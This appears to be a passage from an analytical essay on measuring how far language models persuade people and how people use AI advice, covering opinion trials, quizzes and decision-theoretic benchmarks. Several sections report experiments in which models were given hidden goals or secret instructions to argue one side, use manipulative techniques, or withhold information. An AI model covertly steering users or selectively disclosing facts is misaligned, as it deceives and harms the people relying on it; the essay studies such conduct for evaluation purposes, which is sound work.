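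The 2026 experiment in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* suits this question better because participants learn the correct answer after every question, so they can judge the adviser's record. The adviser is a person or a language model, and its record is either helpful or mixed. On the last question, the adviser always disagrees with the participant and is right half the time. An evaluator could use such data to compute a separate receiver score for each kind of record.

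### A sender score for the quiz

The quiz also limits how well a persuader can do, because each question has two answers and the assigned answer is chosen at random. Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time when Claude was the persuader and 59.9% of the time when a paid human was. Someone who ignored the persuader would choose it 50% of the time.

When the assigned answer is right, a quiz taker who chooses it both complies and answers correctly. When it is wrong, she can do only one of the two. So, averaged over all questions,

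compliance + accuracy ≤ 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5.

A Bayesian's accuracy can't fall below its solo level of 70.2% on average, so her compliance can't exceed 79.8%. A persuader who knew the answers, and how sure each quiz taker was, could reach this limit by getting her to choose the right answer every time it was the target, and the wrong answer 59.6% of the time when that was the target. Claude's sender score is then

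(67.5 − 50) / (79.8 − 50) = 0.59,

and the paid humans' score is 0.33.

These scores are probably a little low because the 79.8% ceiling assumes that the persuader knows the answers, and a ceiling that allowed for its ignorance would be lower. About a third of the questions asked for forecasts, such as whether the Tesla share price would rise, which the persuader could not know. Claude had instructions to treat its own prediction as correct, which is probably why quiz takers chose the answer that Claude presented as right on 88.6% of "truthful" questions but were right on only 82.4%. However, a persuader can exceed the Bayesian ceiling when people trust it too much, as the DeepSeek result suggests.

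The main gap in the data is that quiz takers rated their confidence only in their final answers. Without a rating from before the chat, nobody can estimate how each person updated or calculate a ceiling for the people who actually took part. Adding one question about confidence before each chat would fill this gap.

*Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) describes another experiment that paid both persuaders and targets. Persuaders, who were either people or OpenAI's o3, earned a dollar when the target chose the persuader's preferred option, and targets earned a dollar for choosing the option that was best for them. These payments make it possible to measure both parties' gains, but only 184 trials remained after exclusions. The smallest group had 35 of them, so a success rate near 50% in that group would have a standard error of more than eight percentage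 points.

### Trials of political opinion

Most of the large trials measure political opinions, which can't be scored as right or wrong. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o raised agreement by 11.8 points, GPT-4.5 by 10.5 and Grok-3 by 9.1. A month after one of the experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained.

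Instructions and training affected persuasion more than knowledge of the participant did. Models told to use facts and evidence moved opinions by 10.6 points, against 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. A small Llama model improved from about 6 points to 9 when a second model chose the most promising of at least twelve candidate replies at each turn. Giving the model information about the participant added only 0.4 points.

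An earlier trial by Salvi and colleagues suggested that personal information mattered much more. *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) describes it as a study of 900 people in which GPT-4, given personal data, had 81.2% higher odds of persuading someone than a human without such data. It also reports a "success rate" of 64.4% for GPT-4. Odds of 1.812 to 1 equal a probability of 64.4%, so the second figure is probably the first converted to a probability, not the share of people GPT-4 persuaded.

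In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned voters to talk with a model that advocated for one of the top two candidates. They ran the experiments before the 2024 United States presidential election and the 2025 national elections in Canada and Poland. The conversations changed candidate preferences by more than video advertisements typically do. Participants knew that the model would try to persuade them, so Nature Asia (2025) cautions that the effects may not carry over to real campaigns.

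Most of these comparisons use a control group that receives no persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compares models with skilled people, so we can calculate the adviser gain for the sender. It uses the same kind of 0–100 rating on ten policy questions. Relative to a neutral chat, random online workers raised agreement by 4.7 points, professional canvassers by 6.9, and elite debaters, including four world champions, by 8.3. The AI models, among them Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, raised it by about 14. After about eight hours of coaching with the AI that had beaten them, 43 of the debaters returned and raised agreement by 9.7 points, 4.1 fewer than the AI in that round.

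A further experiment measured donations instead of opinions. Participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking with Claude Opus 4.6 or with a canvasser from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Relative to a neutral chat, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence, so the charity's adviser gain was 14.7 pence per person. Participants who talked with Claude therefore kept 14.7 pence less on average than those who talked with a canvasser, but they may have been glad to give. We can't tell whether the persuasion made them better off without knowing how much they value the charity's work.

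In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied support for a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. In one part of the experiment, a chatbot openly argued against each person's view in a single conversation. The conversation moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, or about half a point on a five-point scale.

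| Trial | Settled fact | Measured beforehand | Person's payoff | Both sides argued | Available scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiz | Yes | No individual beliefs | Pay for right answers | Yes | Sender, receiver, adviser gain |
| 707 political issues | No | Opinion | None | One stance per conversation | Gain over another model |
| Three elections | No | Candidate preference | None | Yes | None |
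| Debaters and canvassers | No | Opinion | None | One stance per issue | Sender's adviser gain |
| Charity donations | No | Willingness to donate | Money kept, value of giving unknown | No | Charity's adviser gain |
| Basic income | No | Opinion | None | Yes | None |

### Why average opinions move

These trials found shifts of about 5 to 14 points on scales from 0 to 100. The maximum shift for Bayesians with calibrated priors is less than one point, so dividing the observed shifts by it would give meaningless scores.

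Participants' opinions may move because they lack facts that favour one side, and some of the evidence fits this explanation. Models persuade best when they supply information, and their advantage over human persuaders was larger among people who knew less about the issue (7.0 points, against 5.4 among those who knew more). But ignorance alone doesn't make a Bayesian's average opinion move. A person who has heard little about rent control should expect good arguments on both sides. When an advocate presents only the arguments in favour, she should allow for what he left out, and her opinion of rent control should rise only if his case is stronger than she expected.

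In the trial with elite debaters, Hackenburg and colleagues let the debaters choose the policy positions they expected to argue most persuasively. The evidence for these positions may be better than the public thinks, in which case rational people would move towards them on average. This explanation is less convincing for a set of 707 issues.

Having a chatbot argue both sides of the same issue is a better test. Velez and colleagues found that opponents of a basic income moved 0.22 standard deviations towards it and supporters moved 0.42 away from it. If the participants had correctly anticipated how good a case a chatbot can make for either side, hearing that case would not have moved them on average, even if each group lacked facts that the other knew. A more likely explanation than missing facts is that many people take a fluent argument as a sign that the claim is true, when it partly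 reflects the arguer's skill.

The coarse scale makes this result less decisive, however. Under the assumptions used earlier for a seven-point scale, with priors spread evenly, rounding alone lets a persuader move the average answer on a five-point scale by up to 7/16 of a point, or about 0.44. The observed shift was 0.49. Measuring the same opinions from 0 to 100 would remove nearly all of the shift that rounding allows.

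Another reply is that people may start from different priors, like Alonso and Câmara's politician and bureaucrat. The participants could then still be rational, but there would be no usable score, because the ceiling would depend on how many of the claims are true, which opinion trials rarely establish.

Treating the outcome as a yes-or-no choice does not restore a ceiling either, because the ceiling would depend on the average rating staying the same. Among people who initially opposed a position in the debater trial, 48% supported it after talking with an AI, compared with between 24% and 34% after talking with the various groups of humans. Suppose that a rating is a person's belief that the policy is good, that she supports it at 50 or above, and that opponents start at 25 on average. If the average stayed at 25, at most half of them could be won over, and the AI would seem to have come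 within two points of that limit. But average agreement in these conversations rose by about 14 points, so the limit does not apply.

Recording beliefs during the conversation would help show what went wrong. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, 2026) introduces a platform that collects belief reports at several points in a dialogue. An evaluator could use these reports to apply Augenblick and Rabin's test of belief movement. Measuring beliefs only before and after the conversation can miss a belief that swung widely and came back.

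### Persuasiveness and false claims

In the trial on 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues also checked the accuracy of 466,769 claims that the models made. Each additional claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The training methods and instructions that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate. This doesn't show that falsehoods persuade better than truths, because a model told to produce more facts may run out of accurate ones.

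The debater trial had similar results. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, while the number of accurate claims accounted for 75%. Hackenburg and colleagues found that accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion. Participants also seemed unable to tell the two apart, since the share of inaccurate claims had a correlation of only 0.05 with the feeling that the partner "lied or made things up".

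An experiment gives stronger evidence that the number of claims matters. When the researchers made an AI write at the length and speed of a debater, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and its advantage over coached debaters disappeared. The restriction also changed the pace and length of the messages, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the number of claims.

Instructing a model to be truthful may not be enough to keep it accurate. In a commentary on the election trial, quoted in Nature Asia, Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai warn of "uneven inaccuracies even under explicit instructions to remain truthful".

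The quiz suggests that language models are more persuasive when they argue for the truth, at least on questions that people know something about. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* summarizes the research differently, saying that AIs are equally persuasive whether they tell the truth or lie. Claude's arguments for wrong answers did change accuracy slightly more than its arguments for right ones, by 15.1 points against 12.2, but more people would otherwise have been right than wrong, so there were more people to mislead. By DellaVigna and Gentzkow's formula for the persuasion rate, Claude won over about 41% of those who would have been wrong and misled about 22% of those who would have been right. For human persuaders the figures are 26% and 11%. Truth was about twice as persuasive in both cases, probably because the quiz takers' own knowledge supported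 it. People discussing an unfamiliar policy have less to check a claim against.

If readers can't distinguish true claims from false ones, whether they gain from a conversation depends almost entirely on the model's honesty. Trials in which the model argues only for the truth can't measure this dependence. In *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026), an AI reduced Republicans' confidence in claims of election fraud that they had endorsed, across two experiments with 1,802 participants. The participants benefited, since their beliefs became more accurate. But the AI never argued that fraud had occurred, so the experiments don't show whether participants were responding to the evidence or would have followed an equally fluent argument that it had.

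### Persuasion in ordinary use

The trials so far have paid people to hold a persuasive conversation with a language model. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects found in these trials do not carry over to the outside world. The experiment by Velez and colleagues is the best evidence for this view, because it measured persuasion in both settings in the same group of people.

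The researchers built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 registered voters in three American states use it for several weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of a basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. This moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of the single open conversation. When opinions were treated as votes on a $1,500 monthly payment, the effect was 1 percentage point, compared with 21 for the open conversation.

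Lack of exposure explains only part of the gap. The secret instructions raised the share of people who heard at least one argument for the assigned side by 51 percentage points. If the people who heard an argument because of the instructions had moved as much as people did in the open conversation, the average effect would have been 0.36 × 0.51, or about 0.18 standard deviations. The estimated effect on them was 0.068 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The secret arguments were shorter, with a median of 54 words naming the policy per conversation, compared with 212 in the open one.

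People with the altered chatbot rated it as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, by about 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. An estimate of a company's gain as the sender should therefore subtract the value of any users it loses. Their use during the eight weeks did not clearly fall, so the size of this loss is uncertain.

Even the effects of open persuasion fade. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. To estimate how a model might affect an election, an evaluator needs to multiply the effect of a conversation by the number of people who have one and by the share of the effect that lasts until they vote. According to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite, elections or voting came up in about 0.5% of conversations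 with Claude in the United States in the last week of September 2026.

### How developers test their models

Google DeepMind used a trial with people in its evaluation of Gemini 3 Pro. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a belief about public policy, finance or health from 0 to 100. They then either talked with a model that argued for one side or read information cards that favoured one side. Afterwards they rated the belief again and made two decisions, one involving money.

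The researchers always gave the model a hidden goal. In one condition, they told it to use particular manipulative techniques. In another, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive people or invent information. They measured how often the model used manipulative techniques and, separately, how much people's beliefs and decisions changed. Beliefs and decisions did not consistently change more when the model used these techniques more often. Results differed between topics and countries, so a single persuasiveness figure for the model would hide large differences.

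Because the cards were also one-sided, the experiment measures what a conversation adds to a biased leaflet, which is a kind of adviser gain. The effect compared with saying nothing could be larger. Akbulut and colleagues use changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harm, partly because causing serious harm in an experiment would be unethical. But some of those changes may have benefited the participants. The quiz can be used to distinguish harmful changes from beneficial ones with little risk to participants, since a wrong answer loses them only a small payment. A developer could add questions on health or finance that have a known best answer, and have the model argue for that answer half of the time.

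Independent researchers have also compared models from different developers. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), participants talked with one of four models, watched a short video of a human advocate, or watched an unrelated video. Velez and colleagues report that such research has found Claude Sonnet models more persuasive than models from OpenAI, Google and xAI.

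### The case for plain treatment effects

For trials of opinion, I think the treatment effect is a better measure than a sender score. It requires random assignment and a clear outcome, but no assumptions about people's priors, payoffs or way of updating. It is also in units that matter to the people who use the result, such as votes, pounds or correct answers, while a sender score would first have to be converted back into these units. One can combine the treatment effect with exposure to predict the effect on a whole population, as in the basic-income experiment.

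A small treatment effect may mean that there was little room to persuade, which is the usual argument for a ceiling. In the debater trial, the AI's advantage over humans was 8.7 points among people who began with relatively low agreement and 3.7 points among those who began with relatively high agreement, so samples with different initial opinions could give quite different estimates for the same model. But an evaluator can address this problem without a model of how people reason, by reporting effects separately by initial opinion or by using the persuasion rate for a yes-or-no outcome.

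Unlike a treatment effect on opinion or a sender score, a receiver score can show whether persuasion helped the person, but only where there is a fact or payoff to check against. In those cases, measuring the right outcome, such as accuracy, gives most of the answer. For example, Claude lowered accuracy by 15 points when it argued for wrong answers, and this treatment effect is easier to interpret than a receiver score of −0.51.

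The most useful part of the theory for interpreting the quiz is its account of what information is worth to the receiver. This explains why both directions of persuasion belong in one average, and why DeepSeek's average loss of 4.6 points is a sign of misplaced trust. The sender's ceiling of 79.8% is less useful. It implies that Claude got a little over half of the influence that a perfect persuader could have had over rational quiz takers, but that figure depends on assumptions the experiment did not test, about how confident the quiz takers were and what the persuader knew.

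## Studies of people making decisions with AI advice

In the quiz, a reader who could tell Claude's honest arguments from its deceptive ones would have gained a lot, but the actual quiz takers gained nothing on average. Researchers who study how doctors, content moderators and others decide with AI advice have a method for calculating how well such an ideal reader could do. The method gives an upper bound for the receiver, much as concavification does for the sender.

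### The best use of a person's judgement and an AI's

Guo and colleagues start from records of past cases. Each record contains a person's own decision D, the AI's output V and the fact that later settled the case. Let R be the average payoff of an ideal Bayesian who knows how often each combination occurs and sees only the items in brackets. The baseline from this framework that came up earlier is R(D), and the *complementary value* of the AI's output is

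R(D, V) − R(D).

Suppose people answer 100 yes-or-no questions and get 70 right. Three AIs each answer 40 of the questions correctly and respond "I don't know" to the other 60. If they guessed on those 60, each would get 70 right on average, the same as the people.

| Questions the AI knows | Best joint score | Complementary value |
|---|---|---|
| 40 that people already get right | 70 | 0 |
| 40 at random | 82 | 0.12 |
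| The 30 that people get wrong, and 10 others | 100 | 0.30 |

With the AI that answers a random 40 questions, the Bayesian uses the AI's answers on those and the person's answers on the rest, which gives 40 + 0.7 × 60 = 82 correct. All three AIs would get the same score on an ordinary accuracy test, but one doesn't improve the person's accuracy at all, while another raises the pair's accuracy to 100%.

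An AI can be worth more alongside a person than alone. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each flag 70% of the sick and 1% of the healthy, and their errors are independent. One flag raises the probability of disease to only 6.5%, but two raise it to 83%. If treatment makes sense only when the probability is above 50%, each flag has value only when combined with the other.

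### Estimating the value from records and text

Nobody knows the true frequencies, so Guo and colleagues estimate them in four steps:

1. Train a predictor to give the probability of the state from V and D together.
2. Train a second predictor that uses D alone.
3. For each case held back from training, turn both probabilities into the action with the highest expected payoff.
4. Score both actions against the known fact, and average the difference.

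Suppose a person answers "yes" to a question whose correct answer is "no". The second predictor gives "yes" a probability of 0.7 and chooses it. The first, which also uses the AI's output, gives "yes" a probability of 0.35 and chooses "no". This question adds 1 to the total.

Two conversations are almost never identical, so a predictor needs some way of grouping similar texts. Guo and colleagues applied their method to radiologists' written reports on chest X-rays after using rule-based software to reduce each report to a list of symptoms marked positive, negative or uncertain. *ComplLLM* (Guo, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model instead, in two passes. The model first lists the findings in each text that might matter, such as an enlarged heart, and the researchers keep those that come up often enough. The model then rereads every text and marks each of these findings as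 present or absent. A regression on these marks and the known outcomes gives the probability of the state.

The same steps would work for a chatbot that recommends offers. Suppose the odds that an offer is good are 3 to 7 when the conversation contains nothing notable. A regression might show that the odds triple when the chatbot names a specific test result and halve when it presses the user with a deadline. If the chatbot only names a test result, the odds are then 9 to 7, a probability of 0.56. If it also presses the user with a deadline, the probability is 0.39.

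The estimated value of information depends on the choice of predictor. On one set of X-ray data, with payoffs between 0 and 1, the estimates for the images were 0.076, 0.086 and 0.108 with three standard predictors. Guo and colleagues prove that correcting a predictor's miscalibrated probabilities can raise the estimate by at most twice the average calibration error, multiplied by the range of payoffs. For these predictors the limit is between 0.05 and 0.08, which is not much smaller than the estimates. A well-calibrated predictor may also miss information in the text. For example, a predictor that always gives the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the estimate it produces is zero. It is therefore safer to treat the estimate as a minimum.

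An evaluator who does not know the person's payoffs can repeat the calculation for many possible payoffs. With two states, the evaluator only needs to check yes-or-no decisions at every belief threshold. Guo and colleagues did this for five models that predict heart problems from X-rays, using thresholds spaced 0.01 apart. One model added the most value to the radiologists' reports at every threshold, so a hospital could prefer it without deciding how bad a missed diagnosis is.

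### An experiment with house prices

Guo and colleagues recruited 421 Americans to test whether complementary value predicts which AI helps people more. Each participant guessed the prices of 12 houses in Ames, Iowa, from six features, then revised the guesses after seeing an AI's predictions. The researchers disguised two features, the year of remodelling and the quality of materials, by renaming and rescaling them. One AI used all six features, with noise added to lower its accuracy. The other used only the four that people could understand. Both were wrong by a little over 14% on average, but the six-feature model had more complementary value.

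Participants saw the prediction alone, with a table of how much each feature had moved it, or with the same table plus highlights. The highlights marked the features through which the AI added most to what people already knew, based on guesses from an earlier group. The table below shows how many percentage points participants' average error fell.

| Explanation | Six-feature model | Four-feature model |
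|---|---|---|
| None | 5.96 | 6.33 |
| Feature table | 5.88 | 6.22 |
| Feature table with highlights | 6.94 | 5.31 |
| All participants | 6.24 | 5.96 |

Guo and colleagues conclude that the model with more complementary information helped people more, but the overall difference was only 0.28 points and could easily be chance (p = 0.555). Without highlights, the six-feature model did slightly worse. The evidence is stronger for the narrower claim that people benefit from the extra information when something shows them where it is. The experiment also created the gap between the two models by design, so it doesn't show how often such gaps arise in practice.

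### Why no way of reasoning can beat the benchmark

Anyone who decides from D and V uses some rule, possibly a random one, to choose an action, and the ideal Bayesian uses the best such rule. A person's average payoff therefore can't exceed R(D, V), whether she follows Bayes' rule, neglects base rates or flips a coin. This is an advantage over the sender's ceiling, which depends on how the receiver updates.

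The bound applies to any agent "restricted to the same signals" (*Explanations are a Means to an End*, 2025), but people often know more than can be seen from their recorded decisions. Suppose someone answers 100 yes-or-no questions. She knows the answers to 40 and guesses the other 60, so she gets 70 right on average. An AI is right 80% of the time on both groups. An analyst who sees only her answers would conclude that the best rule is always to follow the AI, for a score of 80. She can do better by keeping the answers she knows and following the AI on the rest, which gives 40 + 0.8 × 60 = 88. Asking her how confident she is before she sees the advice would correct the analyst's mistake.

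The bound also applies to people's final payoff, not to their improvement. In the house-price experiment, the complementary value was 4.61 percentage points for the six-feature model and 2.00 for the four-feature model, yet participants' errors fell by about 6 points with each. This can happen because R(D) is the payoff from the best possible use of people's first guesses, and the guesses themselves probably earned less. If people start out overconfident, even an AI that adds no information can improve their decisions by making them more cautious. An evaluator should therefore compare people's final payoff with R(D, V) rather than compare their improvement with the complementary value.

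### Relying too much, or on the wrong cases

People often leave most of an AI's information unused. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 5,524 people judged whether videos were fake, before and after seeing an AI's prediction. The AI's predictions contained about 65% of the available information. People's judgements contained about 15% before they saw the AI's prediction and only about 30% afterwards.

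*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* separates two possible causes. People may follow the AI too often or too rarely, or they may follow it on the wrong cases. Suppose a doctor and an AI each give a yes-or-no diagnosis for 100 patients. They agree on 60 patients and are right about 55 of those. They disagree on the other 40:

| Type of illness | Disagreements | Doctor right | AI right |
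|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 12 | 8 |
| Rare | 20 | 3 | 17 |

The doctor is right 70 times in all and the AI 80 times. The best rule is to follow the doctor on common illnesses and the AI on rare ones, which gives 55 + 12 + 17 = 84 right diagnoses. This means following the AI in half of the disagreements, so the right *reliance level* is 50%.

Let R be the best possible payoff (84), R₀ the payoff from always following the better of the two (80), and B the payoff people actually get. Let Rᵐ be the best payoff available to someone who follows the AI as often as they do but chooses the cases perfectly. Then

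reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / (R − R₀),

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / (R − R₀).

A doctor who always defers to the AI gets 80 right. Her reliance loss is 1 and her discrimination loss is 0. Another doctor follows the AI in a random half of each type of disagreement and gets 55 + 10 + 10 = 75 right. His reliance level is perfect, but his discrimination loss is 2.25. Telling him to trust the AI more would help, since he would do better by always following it, but he would gain more from learning which illnesses the AI is good at.

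Many studies count every acceptance of wrong advice as over-reliance. By that standard, even a person using the best rule over-relies in this example, because they follow the AI on three rare illnesses where it is wrong.

Discrimination, or telling right advice from wrong, seems to be the harder skill to improve. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received AI advice that was right in 75% of trials. When the advice came with more detail and explanations, they relied on it more whether it was right or wrong. They followed right advice more often (77.4%, up from 67.8%) but rejected wrong advice less often (35.4%, down from 43.8%). They responded correctly in 66.9% of trials, up from 61.8% but still below the 75% they would have got by always following the AI.

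### Counting the same evidence twice

A doctor starts with even odds that a patient has a disease. An X-ray doubles the odds and a physical examination divides them by three, so she correctly leans against the disease at odds of 2 to 3. An AI then reads the same X-ray and reports that it doubles the odds. If she treats this report as independent evidence, she doubles the odds again, to 4 to 3, and makes the wrong diagnosis. This is the same correlation neglect that a persuader can exploit by repeating himself, but here the AI's report is honest and accurate.

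Amin and colleagues work out when this mistake outweighs the AI's help. Their person estimates a number and loses the square of the error. The *overlap*, λ, is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has. Let τ₀, τ_H and τ_A be the precision of the prior, of the person's evidence and of the AI's, where precision is one divided by the variance. A person who ignores the overlap has an average loss of

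1/T + 2λτ_A/T², with T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A.

Without the AI, her loss is 1/(τ₀ + τ_H). The table takes τ₀ and τ_H as 1 and the overlap as 0.7.

| Precision of the AI | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.33 | 0.500 | 0.750 | 0.514 |
| 0.80 | 0.500 | 0.556 | 0.500 |
| 1.00 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.489 |
| 1.20 | 0.500 | 0.455 | 0.477 |

A better AI makes her decide worse when more than half of its evidence is already hers and its precision is below

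(τ₀ + τ_H)(2λ − 1)/(2λ + 1),

which is 0.33 here. Past that point improvements help, but she would still do better without the AI until its precision reaches 0.8. From about 1.06, the AI does better alone than with her. If the overlap is below one half, the AI always improves her decisions.

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) extends the model to yes-or-no decisions and adds *trust*, β, the weight a person puts on the AI's evidence. If the person ignores the overlap, λ, a stronger AI can make them less accurate when λ is above 1 − β/2. Lower trust therefore offers some protection, because a person who gives the AI's evidence half weight is at risk only when the overlap exceeds 0.75.

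The harm from double counting is small in this model. For example, a person might be right 70% of the time on her own, trust the AI fully and have an overlap of 0.8 with it. Kong and colleagues' formula puts her accuracy at 69.8% with an AI that is right 55% of the time and 69.5% with one that is right 60% of the time. Her accuracy returns to 70% when the AI's reaches about 66%. Even with complete overlap, she would lose only about one percentage point. Double counting alone is therefore unlikely to explain a loss as large as the 4.6 points in the DeepSeek quiz.

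### Studies of conversational models

Kong and colleagues applied their model to ChatBench, a dataset in which 643 people answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8b. This help raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, but people gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a Bayesian would (β = 0.285). GPT-4o alone would have been more accurate than the people using it. In a simulation, trusting GPT-4o the right amount raised accuracy by about 2.6 points, but the same correction made almost no difference with the weaker Llama model.

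Distrust may not be the only reason for the low weight. The model assumes that the conversation gives people all of the AI's information about the question, so β also falls if people ask poor questions or skim the replies. The data are also weak evidence about whether people noticed the overlap, because the overlap was small for both AIs.

The ComplLLM study shows that a developer who chooses advice only by how much information it contains may choose advice that doesn't help people. Guo and colleagues asked 232 people to judge whether conversations with a chatbot were toxic. Everyone saw a recommendation based on one group of earlier raters, and participants who saw nothing else were right 49.8% of the time. Predictions from a model trained directly on the task contained the most information by the Bayesian benchmark, but people who also saw these predictions were right only 48.2% of the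 time. When a language model instead pointed out specific features of the conversation that the recommendation had missed, accuracy rose to 60.9%.

*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) found a similar split in groups choosing between candidates. A language model that facilitated the whole group brought out the most facts about the best candidate. A model that helped members individually brought out fewer, but those groups more reliably used what they knew to make the right choice.

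Researchers can also use people's decisions to train a model to write more helpful explanations. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked people whether short posts came from a person or an AI. The explanations listed features to look for without giving a verdict. The researchers collected 21,263 decisions made with explanations from leading models, and used them to train a predictor of what people would choose after reading a post and an explanation. They then rewarded a language model for explanations that were predicted to lead people to the right answer. In a randomised test with 1,277 new participants, people were right 63.8% of the time with these explanations and 50.2% of the time with the post alone.

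Simulated readers were a poor substitute for people. With the original explanations, simulated readers were right 76.4% of the time, while real people were right 51.3% of the time. When Shu and colleagues trained the predictor on a language model's decisions instead of people's, the resulting explanations raised people's accuracy to only 55.2%.

### What the benchmark leaves out

All these calculations take the AI's output as given and leave out the goals of the AI or the company behind it. Suppose an AI always argues for the wrong answer to yes-or-no questions. A Bayesian with a record of past cases would choose the opposite answer and get every question right, so this AI has the same complementary value as one that always tells the truth. Real users who believed it would get every question wrong. The benchmark would count their loss as a failure to use good information, not as harm done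 by a deceptive adviser.

Selective disclosure causes the reverse problem. An AI that has a lot of information but discloses little of it has a low complementary value, just like one that has little information. To tell the two apart, an evaluator needs the model's private judgement of each case as well as its messages. How much a selection of facts reveals also depends on the reader. *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human-AI Decision-Making* (2026) studies algorithms that choose which facts to show a person. The best algorithm for readers who also consider why those facts were chosen is more complex, and it may confuse readers who take the facts at face value.

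An adviser's aims can prevent the receiver from getting much of the benefit of full information. In *Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026), a person guesses a string of ones and zeros, and an AI that knows the string wants her to guess "one" as often as possible. When the AI uses a signal that is best for itself, her payoff is at most 1.5 times what she would get from her prior alone. If her prior alone would get half of the guesses right, full information would double her payoff, so her receiver score can't exceed 0.5. If the digits are independent, she gains nothing from the AI's signal.

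### One experiment for both ceilings

An experiment could use the same conversations to measure what share of their possible gains the sender and the receiver each get. Suppose participants know that 30% of the offers they see are good. They earn money for accepting good offers and rejecting bad ones, while the sender gains from every acceptance. The model reads a file on each offer, which lets it correctly identify 80% of the good offers and 80% of the bad ones. The experiment would randomly assign each participant to one of seven arms.

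| Arm | What it measures |
|---|---|
| No conversation | Both parties' starting payoffs |
| Conversation about something else | The effect of merely talking to the model |
| Model told to be accurate | The receiver's gain from an honest adviser |
| Model told both payoffs but given no goal | The model's default behaviour |
| Model told to maximise acceptances | The sender's gain |
| The same persuading model, with its past record shown | Misplaced trust or distrust |
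| One-line recommendations of stated reliability | How people update |

*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) already contains instructions for the three versions of the model. All three sets describe the same state and conflict of interest, but one version is told to be honest, one is told to maximize the sender's payoff, and one is told neither. Every arm must include good and bad offers in their true proportions, and the persuading model must argue for both.

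For each offer, the experimenter would need to record:

- the model's own probability that the offer is good, from a separate run with no instruction to persuade;
- the participant's probability and decision before the conversation, her probability after each turn, and her final decision;
- the full text, including any refusal to persuade;
- whether the offer was good.

Ratings of an adviser can't substitute for measuring people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026) found that participants judged chatbots more convincing and trustworthy than human advisers, yet donated about the same amount whether they had talked to a chatbot, a human or nobody.

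The one-line recommendations are there because people may treat an AI's advice differently from other evidence. Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid (2026), in *Learning from an Unknown DGP*, had 377 people estimate the probability that someone in a photograph was over 21, before and after an AI said whether this was more likely than not. People changed their estimates most when the AI contradicted a belief they were nearly sure of. Grether's rule predicts the opposite, since evidence that divides the odds by three lowers a belief of 0.95 by 9 percentage points and a belief of 0.5 by 25. The finding is another reason not to measure the distortion with urns. Kovach and colleagues also point out that there is no single Bayesian answer when people don't know how the advice is produced, so the recommendations need a stated reliability.

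The table shows made-up results for participants who start with a belief of 0.3. They get a payoff of 0.7 by acting on the prior. The sender's Bayesian ceiling is 0.504, the acceptance rate calculated earlier for a model with 80% accuracy.

| | Accurate model | Persuading model |
|---|---|---|
| Best payoff from what the model knew | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Best payoff from its messages | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Participants' payoff | 0.77 | 0.68 |
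| Acceptance rate | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Sender score | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| Receiver score | 0.23 | −0.07 |

The persuading model got 89% of the acceptances that information could have produced among Bayesians, and left participants slightly worse off than with no advice. It withheld information worth 0.06, and participants lost another 0.06 by misreading what it told them. With the accurate model, they lost only 0.03 by misreading, so part of the misreading loss probably comes from how the persuading model wrote. An evaluator would need the second row to tell whether the model had withheld the facts or presented them misleadingly.

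That row is also the hardest to estimate, because it needs a predictor trained on separate conversations from the same arm. If the predictor misses information that the model gave in the text, that information will be counted as withheld. With 2,000 decisions in each arm, the difference in participants' payoff between two arms would have a standard error of about 0.014, or more if each person makes several decisions.

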